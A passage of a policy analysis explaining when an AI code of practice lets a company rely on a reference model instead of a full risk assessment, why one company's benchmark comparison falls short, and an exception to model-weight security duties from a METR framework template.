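The reference model must have completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. The company must know enough about how the reference model works and what safeguards it has, and have no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model can score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. It must not create materially different ways of causing harm, and the company must know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would probably raise the risk.

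Reflection's comparison would not meet these conditions without more evidence. All 12 comparison models appeared after July 2025, so at least one suitable model would need to have completed a full assessment. Requiring a full assessment would also stop the series of three-point steps, because a model that qualified only by comparison could not be the reference for the next one.

The code also makes an exception to its security requirements for model weights. In a template that METR (2025) published for company frameworks, the duty to protect unreleased weights does not apply to a model that is less capable than an open-weight model already released. A thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. The exception covers only security, so the company must still assess the model's risks.
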